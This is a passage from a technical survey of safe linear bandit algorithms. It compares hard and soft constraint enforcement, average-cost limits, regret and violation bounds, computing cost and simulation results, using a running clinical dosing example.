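Requiring efficient computation again worsens the dependence on the dimension d, which would fall from d² to d^(3/2) if the learner could solve an intractable optimisation problem exactly in each stage. Zhang and colleagues show that no learner choosing one ordinary action per query can do better than d^(3/2) in general.

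They also consider a learner that queries many actions in superposition, with a detector that ends the run if it registers an unsafe one. The detector tells the learner directly whether an action is safe, so it doesn't have to estimate any costs. Its regret is of order

d²(log T)^(3/2) + d⁴(log T)²/ε,

where ε is the permitted probability that the detector ends the run. The limits affect this bound only through the logarithm of R/r, where r is the radius of a ball around the safe action that fits inside the safe set and R is the radius of one that contains it. This regret averages over the actions in each superposition and counts unsafe ones as a full unit of loss, so it isn't directly comparable with the other bounds.

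None of this helps in the clinic, because treating a patient gives an ordinary measurement and can't be run backwards. A quantum computer that only processes such measurements doesn't improve the regret rate, since Zhang and colleagues prove that its worst-case regret is still at least of order (d − 1)√T.

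## What is gained by allowing some unsafe actions?

A learner that must keep every action safe has to know a safe action in advance, and its regret bound grows as that action's safety margin shrinks. Two weaker constraints ease these requirements while still applying in every round. The first lets the learner choose an action at random and requires the limit to hold only on average over that choice. The second lets actions exceed the limit as long as the total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

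### A limit on the average cost

Suppose that in round t the learner chooses a policy π_t, which gives each available action a probability, and then draws x_t from it. Let x̄_t be the average action under π_t. The limit becomes

⟨x̄_t, μ*⟩ ≤ τ for every t,

and regret compares the policy's average reward with that of the best policy within the limit.

This relaxation gains nothing on a convex action set. The learner could instead play the average action, which is also in the set and has the same expected reward and cost. In the running example, tossing a coin to choose between (0, 0) and (1, 0) earns no more on average than playing (0.5, 0) every time.

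Allowing some unsafe actions matters when the action set has gaps. Suppose the clinic can give only the standard treatment, with reward 0 and cost 0, or a new one, with reward 1 and cost 0.8, and no dose in between. If every action must cost at most 0.4, the clinic can never use the new treatment. If only the average cost must be at most 0.4, it can give the new treatment to half of its patients and earn an average reward of 0.5 per round.

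The clinic can also find this policy safely. If no treatment has a cost above 1, the clinic can start by giving the new treatment with probability 0.4, because the average cost is then at most 0.4 whatever the new treatment's cost is. In general, the starting probability is (τ − c0)/(1 − c0). This is why multi-armed bandits, which have no solution when the limit applies to every action, become solvable when it applies to the average cost.

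On the full disc, the learner started by going 40% of the way towards an untested action. Here it gives the full new treatment to 40% of patients, chosen at random. Randomising is faster than taking short steps because each measurement of the new treatment is at full strength. To reach a given precision, randomising takes 2.5 times as many rounds as always using the new treatment, while short steps take 6.25 times as many.

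Randomising also works when costs aren't linear, because giving a treatment half as often always halves its contribution to the average cost. Half a dose, by contrast, may have more than half the cost of a full one, so a short step may be unsafe. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore extend their method to nonlinear costs only under the average limit.

### OPLB and the linear program for separate arms

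OPLB (Optimistic-Pessimistic Linear Bandit), by Pacchiano and colleagues, is LC-LUCB with policies in place of actions. In each round, the learner considers every policy whose average action passes the usual cost test. It chooses the policy whose average action scores highest, using the same inflation factor, and draws an action from that policy.

The regret proof for LC-LUCB moves x* towards x0 until the resulting action is certified, which requires a star-convex action set. OPLB doesn't need this condition because it can mix the best policy with the safe action on any set. Its regret has the same order as LC-LUCB's, but the bound has an extra term because the learner's score refers to the average action while its data come from the action it drew. This difference is zero on average, so the extra term is only of order √(dT), multiplied by the inflation factor. With the clinic's constants,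 the term is about 6,500 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 6,200 for LC-LUCB's whole bound.

Finding the best policy can be intractable, even on sets where LC-LUCB is easy to run. For a multi-armed bandit with K arms, Pacchiano and colleagues give a simpler version called OPB. Let U_a be the highest plausible reward of arm a, with an inflated bonus, and P_a its highest plausible cost. OPB chooses the probabilities π_a that

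maximise Σ π_a U_a subject to Σ π_a P_a ≤ τ.

This is a linear program, because OPB adds up the uncertainties of the separate arms instead of computing one width for the mixture. There is always a solution that uses at most two arms, so the learner can check every arm and every pair. If P_1 < τ < P_2, it plays arm 2 with probability

(τ − P_1)/(P_2 − P_1).

In the two-treatment example, suppose the learner estimates the new treatment's cost at 0.8 with a width of 0.1. The highest plausible cost is 0.9, so the learner gives the new treatment to 44% of patients. This share approaches 50% as the width shrinks. With m limits, the solution uses at most m + 1 arms.

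OPB's regret is of order (1 + (1 − r0)/(τ − c0)) · √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. Treating the arms as a linear bandit in K dimensions would give K√T instead of √(KT). The margin τ − c0 still appears in the bound because the learner needs a known safe arm and must stay within the average limit from round 1.

But an average within the limit doesn't make each drawn action safe. Every patient who receives the new treatment has an expected toxicity of 0.8, twice the limit, and this doesn't change as the learner finds out more. Under the best policy, about 5,000 of 10,000 patients receive it. Their total excess over the limit is about 2,000, and it grows in proportion to T.

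### Counting violations

Soft enforcement applies the limit to the actions themselves and adds up every excess:

Viol(T) = Σ max(0, ⟨x_t, μ*⟩ − τ).

If there are several limits, each round adds only the largest excess to the total violation. A cautious round adds zero, so it can't cancel an earlier violation. Papers on soft enforcement usually measure regret in the same way, so a round that earns more than x* adds zero instead of a negative amount. Under this convention, over 10,000 rounds, a clinic that always plays (1, 0) has a violation of 4,000 and no regret, while one that always uses the standard combination has a regret of 8,700 and no violation. To keep both totals small, the learner has to play close to x* in most rounds.

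Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, give a practical reason for counting violations without offsets. A learner that could offset its violations might swing between excessive caution and severe violations, which is unacceptable in a medical trial or wherever someone checks compliance over short periods.

### DOSS: optimism about both reward and cost

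*Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* presents an algorithm called DOSS (Doubly-Optimistic Safe Selection). In each round it finds the same target as ROFUL, the action with the highest UCB score among those that might be safe. But DOSS plays the target itself instead of scaling it back, so it does not need a known safe action. It only requires that some safe action exists.

Allowing some unsafe actions matters when no starting point is known to be safe with a margin. The paper gives the example of a drug whose side effects have to be managed with a proportional dose of a second drug. Giving neither drug is then exactly on the safety limit, with no margin. A learner under hard enforcement would be stuck there, like the clinic with τ = 0, but DOSS can try other doses immediately.

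With high probability, x* is in the optimistic set, so by the usual UCB argument the learner's regret in each round is at most two confidence widths. The lowest plausible cost of x_t is at most τ, so its true cost exceeds τ by at most two confidence widths. By the elliptical potential lemma, total regret and total violation are then both of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, and neither bound depends on a safety margin.

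In the running example, all actions of length 1 tie in round 1, and 37% of them are unsafe. With the data from the 1,000 plays on the circle, DOSS plays ROFUL's target, (0.95, −0.32). This action exceeds the safety limit by 0.16 but earns 0.43 more reward than the scaled-back version that ROFUL plays.

The table compares the bounds for the clinic with those of LC-LUCB, which never violates the limit. It also includes R-COLTS, a sampling method described below.

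| Algorithm | Regret, T = 10,000 | Violation, T = 10,000 | Regret, T = 1,000,000 | Violation, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-LUCB | 6,200 | 0 | 81,500 | 0 |
| DOSS | 1,780 | 1,780 | 23,300 | 23,300 |
| R-COLTS | 3,080 | 3,080 | 40,200 | 40,200 |

Soft enforcement guarantees little in a short run. Over 10,000 rounds, DOSS's violation bound allows an average excess of 0.18 per patient, nearly half the limit. Over a million rounds, the allowed average falls to 0.023.

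The total also doesn't show how large the individual violations are. A total of 100 could mean 1,000 patients exceeding the limit by 0.1 or 200 exceeding it by 0.5. For DOSS, the proof bounds the number of large violations, because a large excess requires a large width, and widths can be large in only a limited number of rounds. Over a million rounds, the clinic would exceed the limit by more than 0.1 in at most about 54,000.

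### Why regret can be much smaller on a polytope

DOSS can do better when the action set is a polytope. Suppose the clinic can only raise the dose of drug A, by an amount x between 0 and 1. The reward is x and the safety constraint is 0.8x ≤ 0.4, so the best safe increase is 0.5.

DOSS begins with x = 1, because that dose might be safe. After 13 such rounds, if the noise averages out, the lowest plausible cost of x = 1 is above 0.4, so DOSS switches to the largest dose that might still be safe. If it knows the cost per unit to within 0.05, this dose is 0.4/0.75 = 0.533, which gives a higher reward than x* but exceeds the limit by 0.027. With the same data, a learner under hard enforcement would play 0.4/0.85 = 0.471, which gives 0.029 less reward than x*.

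As long as the confidence interval contains the true cost, DOSS never chooses a dose below 0.5, so it has no regret. But the amount by which the dose exceeds 0.5 shrinks only like 1/√t, so the total violation grows like √T.

In d dimensions, a corner of a polytope is a point where d limits meet. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* proves that every action of DOSS lies exactly on at least d limits, if one allows each unknown limit to take some plausible value. The proof separates two situations:

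- **The learner is at the wrong limits.** The true limits either don't meet at a safe point or meet at one with a lower reward. DOSS can make this mistake only while its width is at least some fixed gap Γ, so the number of such rounds is of order d² log²T/Γ².
- **The learner is at the right limits.** It may be wrong about exactly where they meet, but because it is optimistic, its action earns at least as much as x*. These rounds add violation and, after the first d rounds, no regret.

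Regret is therefore of order d² log²T/Γ, while the violation remains of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem excludes some degenerate cases, such as two identical limits that both pass through x*. It also doesn't cover the clinic's full disc, because the disc's edge is curved, so only the d√T bound applies there.

No algorithm can keep both total regret and total violation logarithmic on every well-separated polytope. But if the clinic ignores any violation of at most ε, the remaining violation is of order d² log²T/ε. DOSS doesn't need to know ε, so this bound holds for every tolerance at once. On a finite list of actions, regret and violation are both polylogarithmic even without a tolerance, because the learner only has to decide which actions are safe, without locating a boundary precisely.

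Even with only a few arms, a learner that picks among them at random can get arbitrarily close to the safety boundary, because the probabilities can take any value. Ben Yahmed and colleagues study a learner that must earn a minimum average revenue from every arm, as when a film platform guarantees income to each of its suppliers. A platform can keep regret polylogarithmic by using their algorithm that is optimistic about the revenue limits, but the violation is then of order √T. Their pessimistic algorithm has polylogarithmic violation and regret of order √T.

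### E-COLTS: sampling with forced exploration

DOSS must search a generally non-convex set, which is intractable in the worst case. Gangrade and Saligrama replace this search with Thompson sampling in two algorithms, E-COLTS and R-COLTS. Both find a target as S-COLTS does, with shared noise for rewards and costs, but play it without scaling it back.

Without a known safe action, a bad draw can leave no action that satisfies the sampled limit. The look-back proof for S-COLTS also shrinks an earlier target towards the known safe action, so it needs a substitute. E-COLTS solves both problems by exploring (the E is for "exploratory"). By round t, it has to have spent at least

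(1 + √(3d)) β_t √(dt)

rounds on a fixed set of d actions that point in different directions, which it plays in turn. If a draw leaves no available action, it plays the next one from this set too.

Forced exploration makes every width shrink at least as fast as t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Any action that is strictly below the limit will therefore eventually satisfy every sampled limit, with high probability. The learner doesn't have to know which action this is, and the proof can use whichever gives the best bound. For an action a with reward r_a and cost c_a < τ, regret is of order

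(1 + (r* − r_a)/(τ − c_a)) · d^(3/2)√T,

up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that contains 1/(τ − c_a)⁴ but grows only logarithmically with T. The violation is of order d^(3/2)√T.

In the running example, the standard combination has a ratio (r* − r_a)/(τ − c_a) of 2.2. The action (0.6, −0.8) has the same margin and a higher reward, so its ratio is only 0.7. S-COLTS could benefit from this action only if the clinic knew it was safe, but E-COLTS's bound improves even if nobody knows the action is safe.

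Exploration can cause harm. Over 10,000 rounds, the clinic would have to make about 750 exploratory plays. If these alternated between (1, 0) and (0, 1), they would add about 220 to the violation. Gangrade and Saligrama expect that forced exploration is largely unnecessary in practice, because a learner with low regret tends to explore every direction anyway, but they have not proved this.

### R-COLTS: sampling until one draw is good enough

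R-COLTS (for "resampling") makes many draws in each round instead of forcing exploration. It ignores draws that leave no available action, finds the best action for each remaining draw, and plays the one with the highest sampled reward.

At least 28% of draws allow x* and give it a sampled reward of at least r*. The learner needs only one such draw, so the number of draws per round only has to grow like log t. With the theorem's settings and δ = 0.01, this is 25 draws in round 1 and 96 in round 10,000.

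If one of the draws is good, the winning action has a sampled reward of at least r* and satisfies the constraint from its own draw. As in S-COLTS, its true reward and constraint value differ from the sampled ones by at most its enlarged width, W_t(x_t). The learner therefore loses at most W_t(x_t) in reward and exceeds the limit by at most the same amount. Regret and violation are both of order d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors. As with DOSS, the bounds do not depend on a safety margin, but sampling makes them larger by a factor of √d.

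R-COLTS needs only one safe action to exist, even if that action is exactly on the limit. Suppose the clinic demands the largest possible reduction in toxicity by setting τ = −1. Then the only safe action is (−0.8, −0.6), which has no margin. E-COLTS has no regret guarantee in this case, but the bounds for R-COLTS and DOSS still hold.

### Running totals are a different promise

*An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) guarantees zero cumulative violation after a number of rounds that doesn't depend on T. Cautious rounds can offset unsafe ones in this running total, so the guarantee is not necessarily stronger than the results above.

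Their algorithm uses a primal-dual method, which attaches a price to each cost. The learner runs a form of UCB on the reward minus the priced costs. The price rises when costs have been running above the limit and falls when they have been below it. With m limits, regret is of order

(m^0.75/s + d)√T,

up to logarithmic factors, where s is Slater's constant, a measure of how far below the limits it is possible to stay.

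Suppose the clinic gives 1,000 patients the action (1, 0) and the next 1,000 the standard combination. The first group exceeds the limit by 400 in total and the second stays below it by 400, so the running total is zero. If rounds below the limit don't offset rounds above it, the violation is 400.

### Matching the guarantee to the harm

Suppose too high a dose can destroy a patient's liver. Treating the next patient cautiously does not help the one who was harmed, so it isn't enough to limit a running total or an average over a random choice of dose. Soft enforcement is also unsuitable, because its largest violations tend to come early, when the learner knows least. The clinic needs hard enforcement, so it must find a safe starting dose and accept slower learning.

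Some medical limits are less strict. Chen and colleagues point out that a slightly larger drop in a liver-function score has practically the same effect on a patient's health. If the damage is gradual and reversible, many small violations may be acceptable.

Harm adds up for the company that sends app notifications. Suppose it sets a limit of 2% on the probability that a customer opts out because of a message. If the total violation is 30, the company expects to lose about 30 more customers than if the messages over the limit had been exactly at it. With DOSS or R-COLTS, this total grows more slowly than the number of messages, and the company doesn't have to know a safe message in advance. If it only cares how many customers it has left at the end of the year, a week below the limit can make up for a week above it, and the running total used by Liu and colleagues is enough.

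## How do the algorithms compare in computing time and in simulations?

All of these algorithms update least-squares estimates after every round, which takes little time. Choosing the next action takes much longer, and the time depends on which function the algorithm maximises and on the shape of the set it searches.

### Why exact UCB is hard

LC-LUCB and the second phase of Safe-LUCB choose the action in the certified set with the highest score, which is the estimated reward plus a bonus. The bonus is convex (it curves upwards like a bowl), so the highest scores lie on the edge of the set and there may be many separate peaks. If the doses of d drugs can each vary independently between −1 and 1, the action set is a cube with 2^d corners, any of which could be a peak. Four drugs give 16 corners and twenty give more than a million.

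The clinic has only two drugs, so it can try many directions. With 32 evenly spaced rays, every direction is within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of a ray. In ten dimensions, the same precision would take more than 7 billion rays.

The polytope relaxation described earlier avoids this search but adds a factor of √d to the regret bound. For any fixed reward vector, the learner maximises a linear function over a convex set, so every local maximum is also a global one. The best achievable reward is a convex function of the reward vector, so its maximum over the polytope is at one of the 2d corners.

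Amani and colleagues use this relaxation in their simulations. In their version, the cost test also uses √d times the usual width, so it certifies fewer actions. After the clinic's 1,000 plays on the circle of radius 0.4, it certifies actions only up to 63% of the way to x*, instead of 71%.

### Curved limits and straight limits

Safe-LTS solves one problem per round instead of 2d, because a single random draw takes the place of all the corners. Its cost test can be written as

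β_t √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x) ≤ τ − ⟨x, μ̂_t⟩.

This is a second-order cone constraint, in which the length of a transformed vector must not exceed a linear function. Pacchiano and colleagues write that Safe-LTS can still be intractable on a convex action set, although their summary table lists it as tractable. It is tractable as long as the learner can efficiently maximise a linear function over the action set with this extra constraint, which it can for discs, cubes and most other simple shapes.

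S-COLTS replaces the conic constraint with the linear one ⟨x, μ̃_t⟩ ≤ τ. If the action set is a polytope, the problem becomes a linear program. According to Gangrade and Saligrama, conic constraints often make the optimisation ten times slower than linear ones.

The conic problem also becomes harder to solve accurately as the run goes on. A learner with low regret plays mostly in one direction, so V_t grows roughly like t in that direction and like √t in the others. The matrix V_t^(−1/2) in the constraint then stretches some directions about t^(1/4) times as much as others. This ratio is about 10 after 10,000 rounds and 32 after a million. For the clinic, S-COLTS would probably save less time, because the curved edge of the disc remains as a constraint.

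Scaling the target back takes almost no time. When the safe action is the origin, the scaling factor is the smaller of 1 and τ divided by the target's highest plausible cost. The optimisation can be approximate, because an error of 1/t in round t adds only about log T to the regret. Standard solvers reach that accuracy in a number of steps proportional to log t.

R-COLTS solves one problem for every draw. With the settings used earlier, this comes to about 880,000 problems over 10,000 rounds, compared with at most 10,000 for E-COLTS. The draws within a round are independent, so several processors can share the work.

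DOSS and ROFUL must search the optimistic set, which generally isn't convex. An action belongs to this set if at least one plausible cost vector makes it safe, so the set is a union of many pieces. In d dimensions, replacing each ellipsoid with a polytope leaves 2d choices for the reward vector and 2d for each cost vector, or (2d)^(m+1) optimization problems for m limits. That is a manageable 64 problems with four dimensions and one limit, but 3.6 trillion with nine dimensions and nine limits.

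| Algorithm | What it solves in each round on a general convex set |
|---|---|
| LC-LUCB, and Safe-LUCB after exploring | an NP-hard problem |
| The same two with a reward polytope | 2d problems with one conic constraint per limit |
| Safe-LTS | one problem with one conic constraint per limit |
| S-COLTS | one problem with linear limits, then a scaling step |
| E-COLTS | at most one problem with linear limits |
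| R-COLTS | on the order of log t problems with linear limits |
| DOSS and ROFUL | an NP-hard problem |
| The same two with polytopes | (2d)^(m+1) problems with linear limits |

### The easy case of a few directions

Most of these differences disappear when the action set consists of a few segments that start at the safe action. Pacchiano and colleagues show that LC-LUCB then needs only a line search on each segment to find the farthest certified point. The algorithm's score is convex along each segment, so its maximum over the certified part is at either the safe action or the farthest certified point. The learner therefore compares only the safe action and the farthest certified point on each segment.

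If the safe action is the origin, the line search is unnecessary. The cost and its width both grow in proportion to the distance, so a single division again gives the farthest certified point. The same applies to ROFUL's optimistic set, because the lowest plausible cost is also proportional to distance. An algorithm that is NP-hard to run on a general convex set can therefore run on a hundred segments in a fraction of a second per round.

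Checking the segments one at a time isn't enough for OPLB, the version for a limit on the average cost, because OPLB chooses a random mixture of actions, and the average of a mixture can lie between the segments. For 100 separate arms, OPB's search over single arms and pairs covers at most 5,050 candidates.

### Exploring first and sampling

The simulations below all use artificial problems with exactly linear rewards and costs, not records from patients, app users or power grids, the applications that motivate the papers. They can show which algorithm learns faster when the linear model is correct, but not how often that is the case.

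Amani and colleagues tested their exploration phase on the square where UCB on the certified set was still stuck after 50,000 rounds. They began a run of 100,000 rounds with 1,054 rounds of random exploration. The certified set contained the best action as soon as the second phase began, and regret per round was much lower. The large slack in this test favoured exploring first.

The test of GSLUCB averaged results over 20 random problems in four dimensions. Five of the 15 actions came from the seed set, so the learner always had a safe action to play. GSLUCB did much better than Safe-LUCB with the general formula for the exploration phase.

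Moradipari and colleagues compared Safe-LTS with Safe-LUCB and with UCB on the certified set over 10,000 rounds. An action could be any four-dimensional vector with entries between −1 and 1. They drew the reward and cost vectors from a normal distribution and the limit uniformly from 0 to 1. Safe-LTS had the lowest average regret over 30 such problems, and its results varied much less from problem to problem than those of the two UCB methods.

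Two features of this comparison favoured Safe-LTS. Safe-LUCB used the polytope relaxation, which in four dimensions doubles the nominal width and loses UCB's theoretical advantage in d. The horizon was also short for an algorithm that explores first. In a separate two-dimensional test, the limit was 0.11 and the best safe action was exactly at that limit. The general formula for Safe-LUCB would make the exploration phase longer than the whole run, so the algorithm must have either explored throughout or used a shorter phase than its theory requires.

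To measure what Safe-LTS loses by not knowing the constraint, Moradipari and colleagues also compared it on 20 random problems with ordinary Thompson sampling that was given the true safe set. Safe-LTS had higher regret, but of the same order, which they take as evidence that its certified set grows quickly. With vectors and limits drawn this way, the constraint changes the best action in only about 40% of problems. In the rest, the best action satisfies the constraint with slack, so the learner can eventually certify it.

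### Sampling and a larger bonus

Safe-LTS beat Safe-LUCB in tests by Moradipari and colleagues, who proposed it, but lost to LC-LUCB in tests by Pacchiano and colleagues. These results are compatible because LC-LUCB, unlike Safe-LUCB, doesn't have a fixed exploration phase. Moradipari and colleagues had already found that UCB with an enlarged bonus, the idea behind LC-LUCB, beat Safe-LTS on randomly generated problems.

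They also found a problem on which regret with the enlarged bonus grew almost linearly over the run. The safety limit was only 0.0615. If the actions formed the square with entries between −1 and 1, the bonus was at least 29 times the ordinary one, while the best safe action earned 0.35 per round. This result is consistent with LC-LUCB's √T guarantee because, for such a large factor, the bound over 10,000 rounds is several times the regret of always playing the safe action.

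In their first test, Pacchiano and colleagues used ten-dimensional actions lying on ten line segments from the origin. The reward vector was (0, 1, …, 9) scaled to length 1, and the cost vector was the reward vector in reverse order. The segments ended at the ten cyclic shifts of the reward vector. They averaged ten runs at each of three cost limits, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. LC-LUCB kept to the limit and had lower regret than Safe-LTS at all three, and learning was slowest at 0.2.

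This design makes the safety problem easier than it looks. The reward and cost vectors add up to a constant vector, so the reward and cost of every far end add up to the same number, about 1.42. The segment with the highest reward therefore has the lowest cost:

| Far end | Reward | Cost | Best safe reward on the segment at a limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted vector | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
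| Shifted by one place | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Shifted by five places | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.13 |

The test shows that LC-LUCB can find a good direction quickly, but the learner never has to choose between a direction with more reward and one with less cost. The limit binds at the optimum only in the run at 0.2, because the best action already satisfies the limits of 0.5 and 0.8.

The second test used the unit ball in five and ten dimensions, with random reward and cost vectors of length 1 and a random limit between 0 and 1. LC-LUCB again had lower average regret over ten problems in each dimension. Two random directions in ten dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so the action with the highest reward tends to have a cost near zero. On the full ball, the constraint would change the best action in only about 13% of ten-dimensional problems and 19% of five-dimensional ones. An average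 over ten problems would include only one or two in which safety reduces the achievable reward.

Pacchiano and colleagues approximated the ball with random rays so that they could run LC-LUCB on it. They give the number of rays as 100 in one place and 1,000 in another. In ten dimensions, a typical direction is about 45 degrees from the nearest of 100 random rays and about 33 degrees from the nearest of 1,000, so the approximate problem is quite different from the original. The comparison is fair only if both algorithms choose from the same rays.

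The regret bounds also give a reason to expect LC-LUCB to do better in these tests. Because LC-LUCB searches the segments exactly, its bound lacks the extra factor of √d in Safe-LTS's bound, which is about 3.2 in ten dimensions.

### Choosing a direction first

Hutchinson and colleagues compared ROFUL with GenOP, which uses a fixed inflation factor. Each trial had ten random directions and random reward and cost vectors. They ran 30 trials with loose limits, drawn from 0.25 to 1, and 30 with tight limits, drawn from 0.05 to 0.25.

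With loose limits, ROFUL had lower regret on average. With tight limits, the averages were similar, but GenOP's results varied less from trial to trial. ROFUL's advantage with loose limits is expected, because GenOP's factor never decreases, while ROFUL behaves like ordinary UCB once it can certify its target. If the known bound on the reward vector is 1, GenOP's factor is between 3 and 9 for the loose limits and between 9 and 41 for the tight ones.

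Another simulation ran ROFUL on 30 random problems in which the vector of constraint values had to lie within a ball. The regret divided by √t levelled off, which is consistent with the √T bound.

In the last comparison, which used d = 10 and segments along the coordinate directions, ROFUL had clearly lower regret than Safe-PE, even though Safe-PE's regret bound grows more slowly with d. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that elimination-based methods often perform worse than UCB in practice, even without a safety constraint.

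The constants help to explain why. In ten dimensions, the smaller power of d lowers Safe-PE's bound by a factor of only 3.2, while the constant in its proof is 80 times ROFUL's in the clinic example. Safe-PE also ignores older data in its estimates and uses rounds on directions that look poor. ROFUL's bound holds for every action set, so it may be far too loose for one with only ten directions.

### Using less noise than the proofs require

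The proofs use noise or bonuses sized for the worst case, and the experiments suggest that smaller values usually work better. The theorem for S-COLTS uses noise vectors of length √(3d) in d dimensions. Gangrade and Saligrama recommend length 1 in practice and report that it works well in their simulations. This reduces the noise by a factor of 2.4 in two dimensions and 5.5 in ten.

The regret theorem then does not apply, because its proof requires a fixed positive probability that the noise ζ_t has a component of at least 1 in the direction that matters for x*. A random vector of length 1 has such a component with probability zero.

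In practice, the estimates are rarely as wrong as the proof allows. The table shows how often a draw in two dimensions both allows x* and gives it a sampled reward of at least r*, depending on how much worse the errors in the reward and cost estimates make x* look.

| Error in both estimates of x* | Noise of length √6, as in the theorem | Noise of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Half a confidence width | 43% | 33% |
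| A full confidence width | 37% | 0% |

So the smaller noise has little downside when the estimates are reasonably good. It can still fail, for example because of the trap actions described earlier, and Gangrade and Saligrama warn that it doesn't help on every problem.

With smaller noise, S-COLTS also plays the safe action fewer times, because the number of these plays grows with the square of the enlarged width. For the clinic that starts from (0.45, 0) with an unknown margin, noise of length 1 cuts the number to about a third, which is still at least 50,000 plays.

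In their simulations of E-COLTS, Gangrade and Saligrama also drop most of the forced exploration. The learner explores only when a draw leaves no action available, and they report good regret. On the clinic's full disc, every draw leaves the standard combination available, so the learner would skip the roughly 750 exploratory plays counted earlier. When exploration is necessary, Gangrade and Saligrama expect random actions from the whole set to work better than a fixed rotation.

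Moradipari and colleagues suggest reducing the noise of Safe-LTS over time, since the learner needs less of it as the certified set grows. In their version, the threshold that the noise must reach with a fixed probability falls in a straight line to zero:

(1 + 2LS/τ)(1 − t/T).

For the clinic, it starts at 6 and drops below 1, the value for ordinary Thompson sampling, in the last sixth of the run. This version had lower regret than Safe-LTS with constant noise on 20 random problems, but its regret has no proven bound because the proof requires the full threshold in every round. The learner also has to know T in advance.

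LC-LUCB's inflation factor can also be lowered. A clinic could start with a value between 1.25, the threshold in the example where the learner got stuck, and 6, the value the proof requires, but it would lose the regret guarantee. With a factor of 1, the learner could get stuck again.

None of these changes makes Safe-LTS, S-COLTS or LC-LUCB less safe, because the cost test stays the same. The width in that test is the one quantity that a user can't safely tune for performance. A smaller width would let the learner move towards x* faster, but the test could then certify actions that break the limit.

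## What does the safety guarantee promise, and when does it fail?

All the algorithms that allow no violations guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action in the run has an expected cost within the limit.

δ bounds the probability that a run ever takes an unsafe action, not the share of actions that are unsafe. With δ = 0.01, if a hundred clinics each ran the algorithm, on average at most one would ever give a combination with an expected toxicity above 0.4. The confidence ellipsoid at that clinic has failed to contain μ*, so the guarantee doesn't limit how often or by how much the expected toxicity exceeds 0.4.

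### Expected cost and the cost that occurs

The guarantee covers the expected cost of each action, not the cost that a particular patient experiences. In the running example, the expected cost of x* is exactly at the limit of 0.4. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, half of the patients who receive x* have a measured cost above the limit. The share is 31% for an action with an expected cost of 0.35 and 16% for one with an expected cost of 0.30, and it approaches one half as the learner gets closer to x*.

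How much this matters depends on the source of the noise. If the noise is laboratory error, the patient's actual toxicity equals the expected cost, which is within the limit. If patients react differently to the same dose, half of them suffer more toxicity than the limit allows.

Dragazis and Pacchiano address the second case. In their model, a patient with measurements X_t receives a dose α_t between 0 and 1, and the cost is

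C_t = g(α_t) · (⟨X_t, μ*⟩ + noise),

where g is a known dose–response curve that rises from 0 to 1. A higher dose increases both the average cost and its variability. They require that C_t itself is at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ. A standard bound on the tails of the noise shows that this holds if

g(α_t) · (⟨X_t, μ*⟩ + σ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

Suppose a patient's expected toxicity at the full dose is 0.8, with σ = 0.1 and g(α) = α. A limit of 0.4 on expected toxicity allows half the full dose. With δ = 0.01, the noise term is 0.30, and the permitted dose falls to 0.36 of the full dose. The expected toxicity is then 0.29, and if the noise is normal, about 0.1% of such patients exceed 0.4. This is well below the permitted 1% because the tail bound covers every sub-Gaussian distribution.

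This limit applies to each round separately, so over 10,000 patients it allows about 100 to exceed 0.4. To be 99% sure that no patient exceeds 0.4, the clinic could set δ to one in a million, which lowers the dose only from 0.36 to 0.30. These figures assume that the clinic knows μ*. The learner instead uses the highest plausible cost, and its estimate has a separate chance of failure, δ′.

The algorithm's regret is of order d√T, with a factor that grows as τ shrinks but doesn't depend on δ. This regret leaves out the reward lost to the stricter limit, because it compares the learner with the best policy under the same limit. That policy gives this patient a dose of 0.36 instead of 0.5.

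Caution also slows learning less in this model than in the running example. Dividing a measurement by g(α_t) gives an estimate of the full-dose cost that is equally noisy at every dose, so a small dose is as informative as a large one. This would not hold if the laboratory error were equally large at every dose.

In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments, the measured cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds. With an algorithm that limits only the expected cost, it exceeded the limit in 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on the limit. These high costs didn't violate the second algorithm's guarantee, which doesn't cover individual outcomes.

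They also used NASA records of ageing batteries, with the current as the dose, the voltage change as the reward and the temperature as the cost. They fitted linear models to about half of the records and treated the fitted vectors as the true parameters when testing on the rest. This made the linear model correct by construction, so the test can't show what happens when the model is wrong.

Another option is to constrain the average of some function of the outcome, which *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (2020) suggests as a way to express risk aversion. For example, if the function equals 1 when toxicity exceeds 0.4 and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of exceeding 0.4, and the clinic could require that probability to be at most 5%. But that probability is usually not a linear function of the doses, even when the average toxicity is.

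### A norm bound that is too low

The learner relies on S, the assumed upper bound on the length of μ*, most heavily at the start, when it has no data. The table shows the first certified disc in the running example for several values of S, using the norm test (radius τ/S) and the closed form (radius τ/β_1). Because μ* has length 1 in this example, the highest true cost in each disc equals its radius, so any radius above 0.4 is unsafe.

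| Assumed bound S | Radius from the norm test | Radius from the closed form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1, the true length | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1, the whole action set | 0.72 |

With S = 0.5, a third of the actions on the edge of the larger disc break the limit. A learner that explores by drawing actions from that edge would break the limit in about a third of its exploration rounds. The closed form tolerates values of S down to about 0.70, because its allowance for noise happens to cover the error.

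The problem becomes less serious as the learner collects data in every direction, but by then the learner has already taken the unsafe actions. S affects β_t only through the allowance for penalty bias, and that bias shrinks with more such data. After the 1,000 plays on the circle in the earlier example, the bias is only 0.11, so even S = 0.5 allows more than enough for it.

Research on safe Bayesian optimisation has examined this problem in more detail. These methods also try only inputs believed to be safe, but they model the unknown function as a Gaussian process. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, needs a bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This norm measures how large and irregular the function is, and for a linear function with the standard linear kernel, it is the length of μ*.

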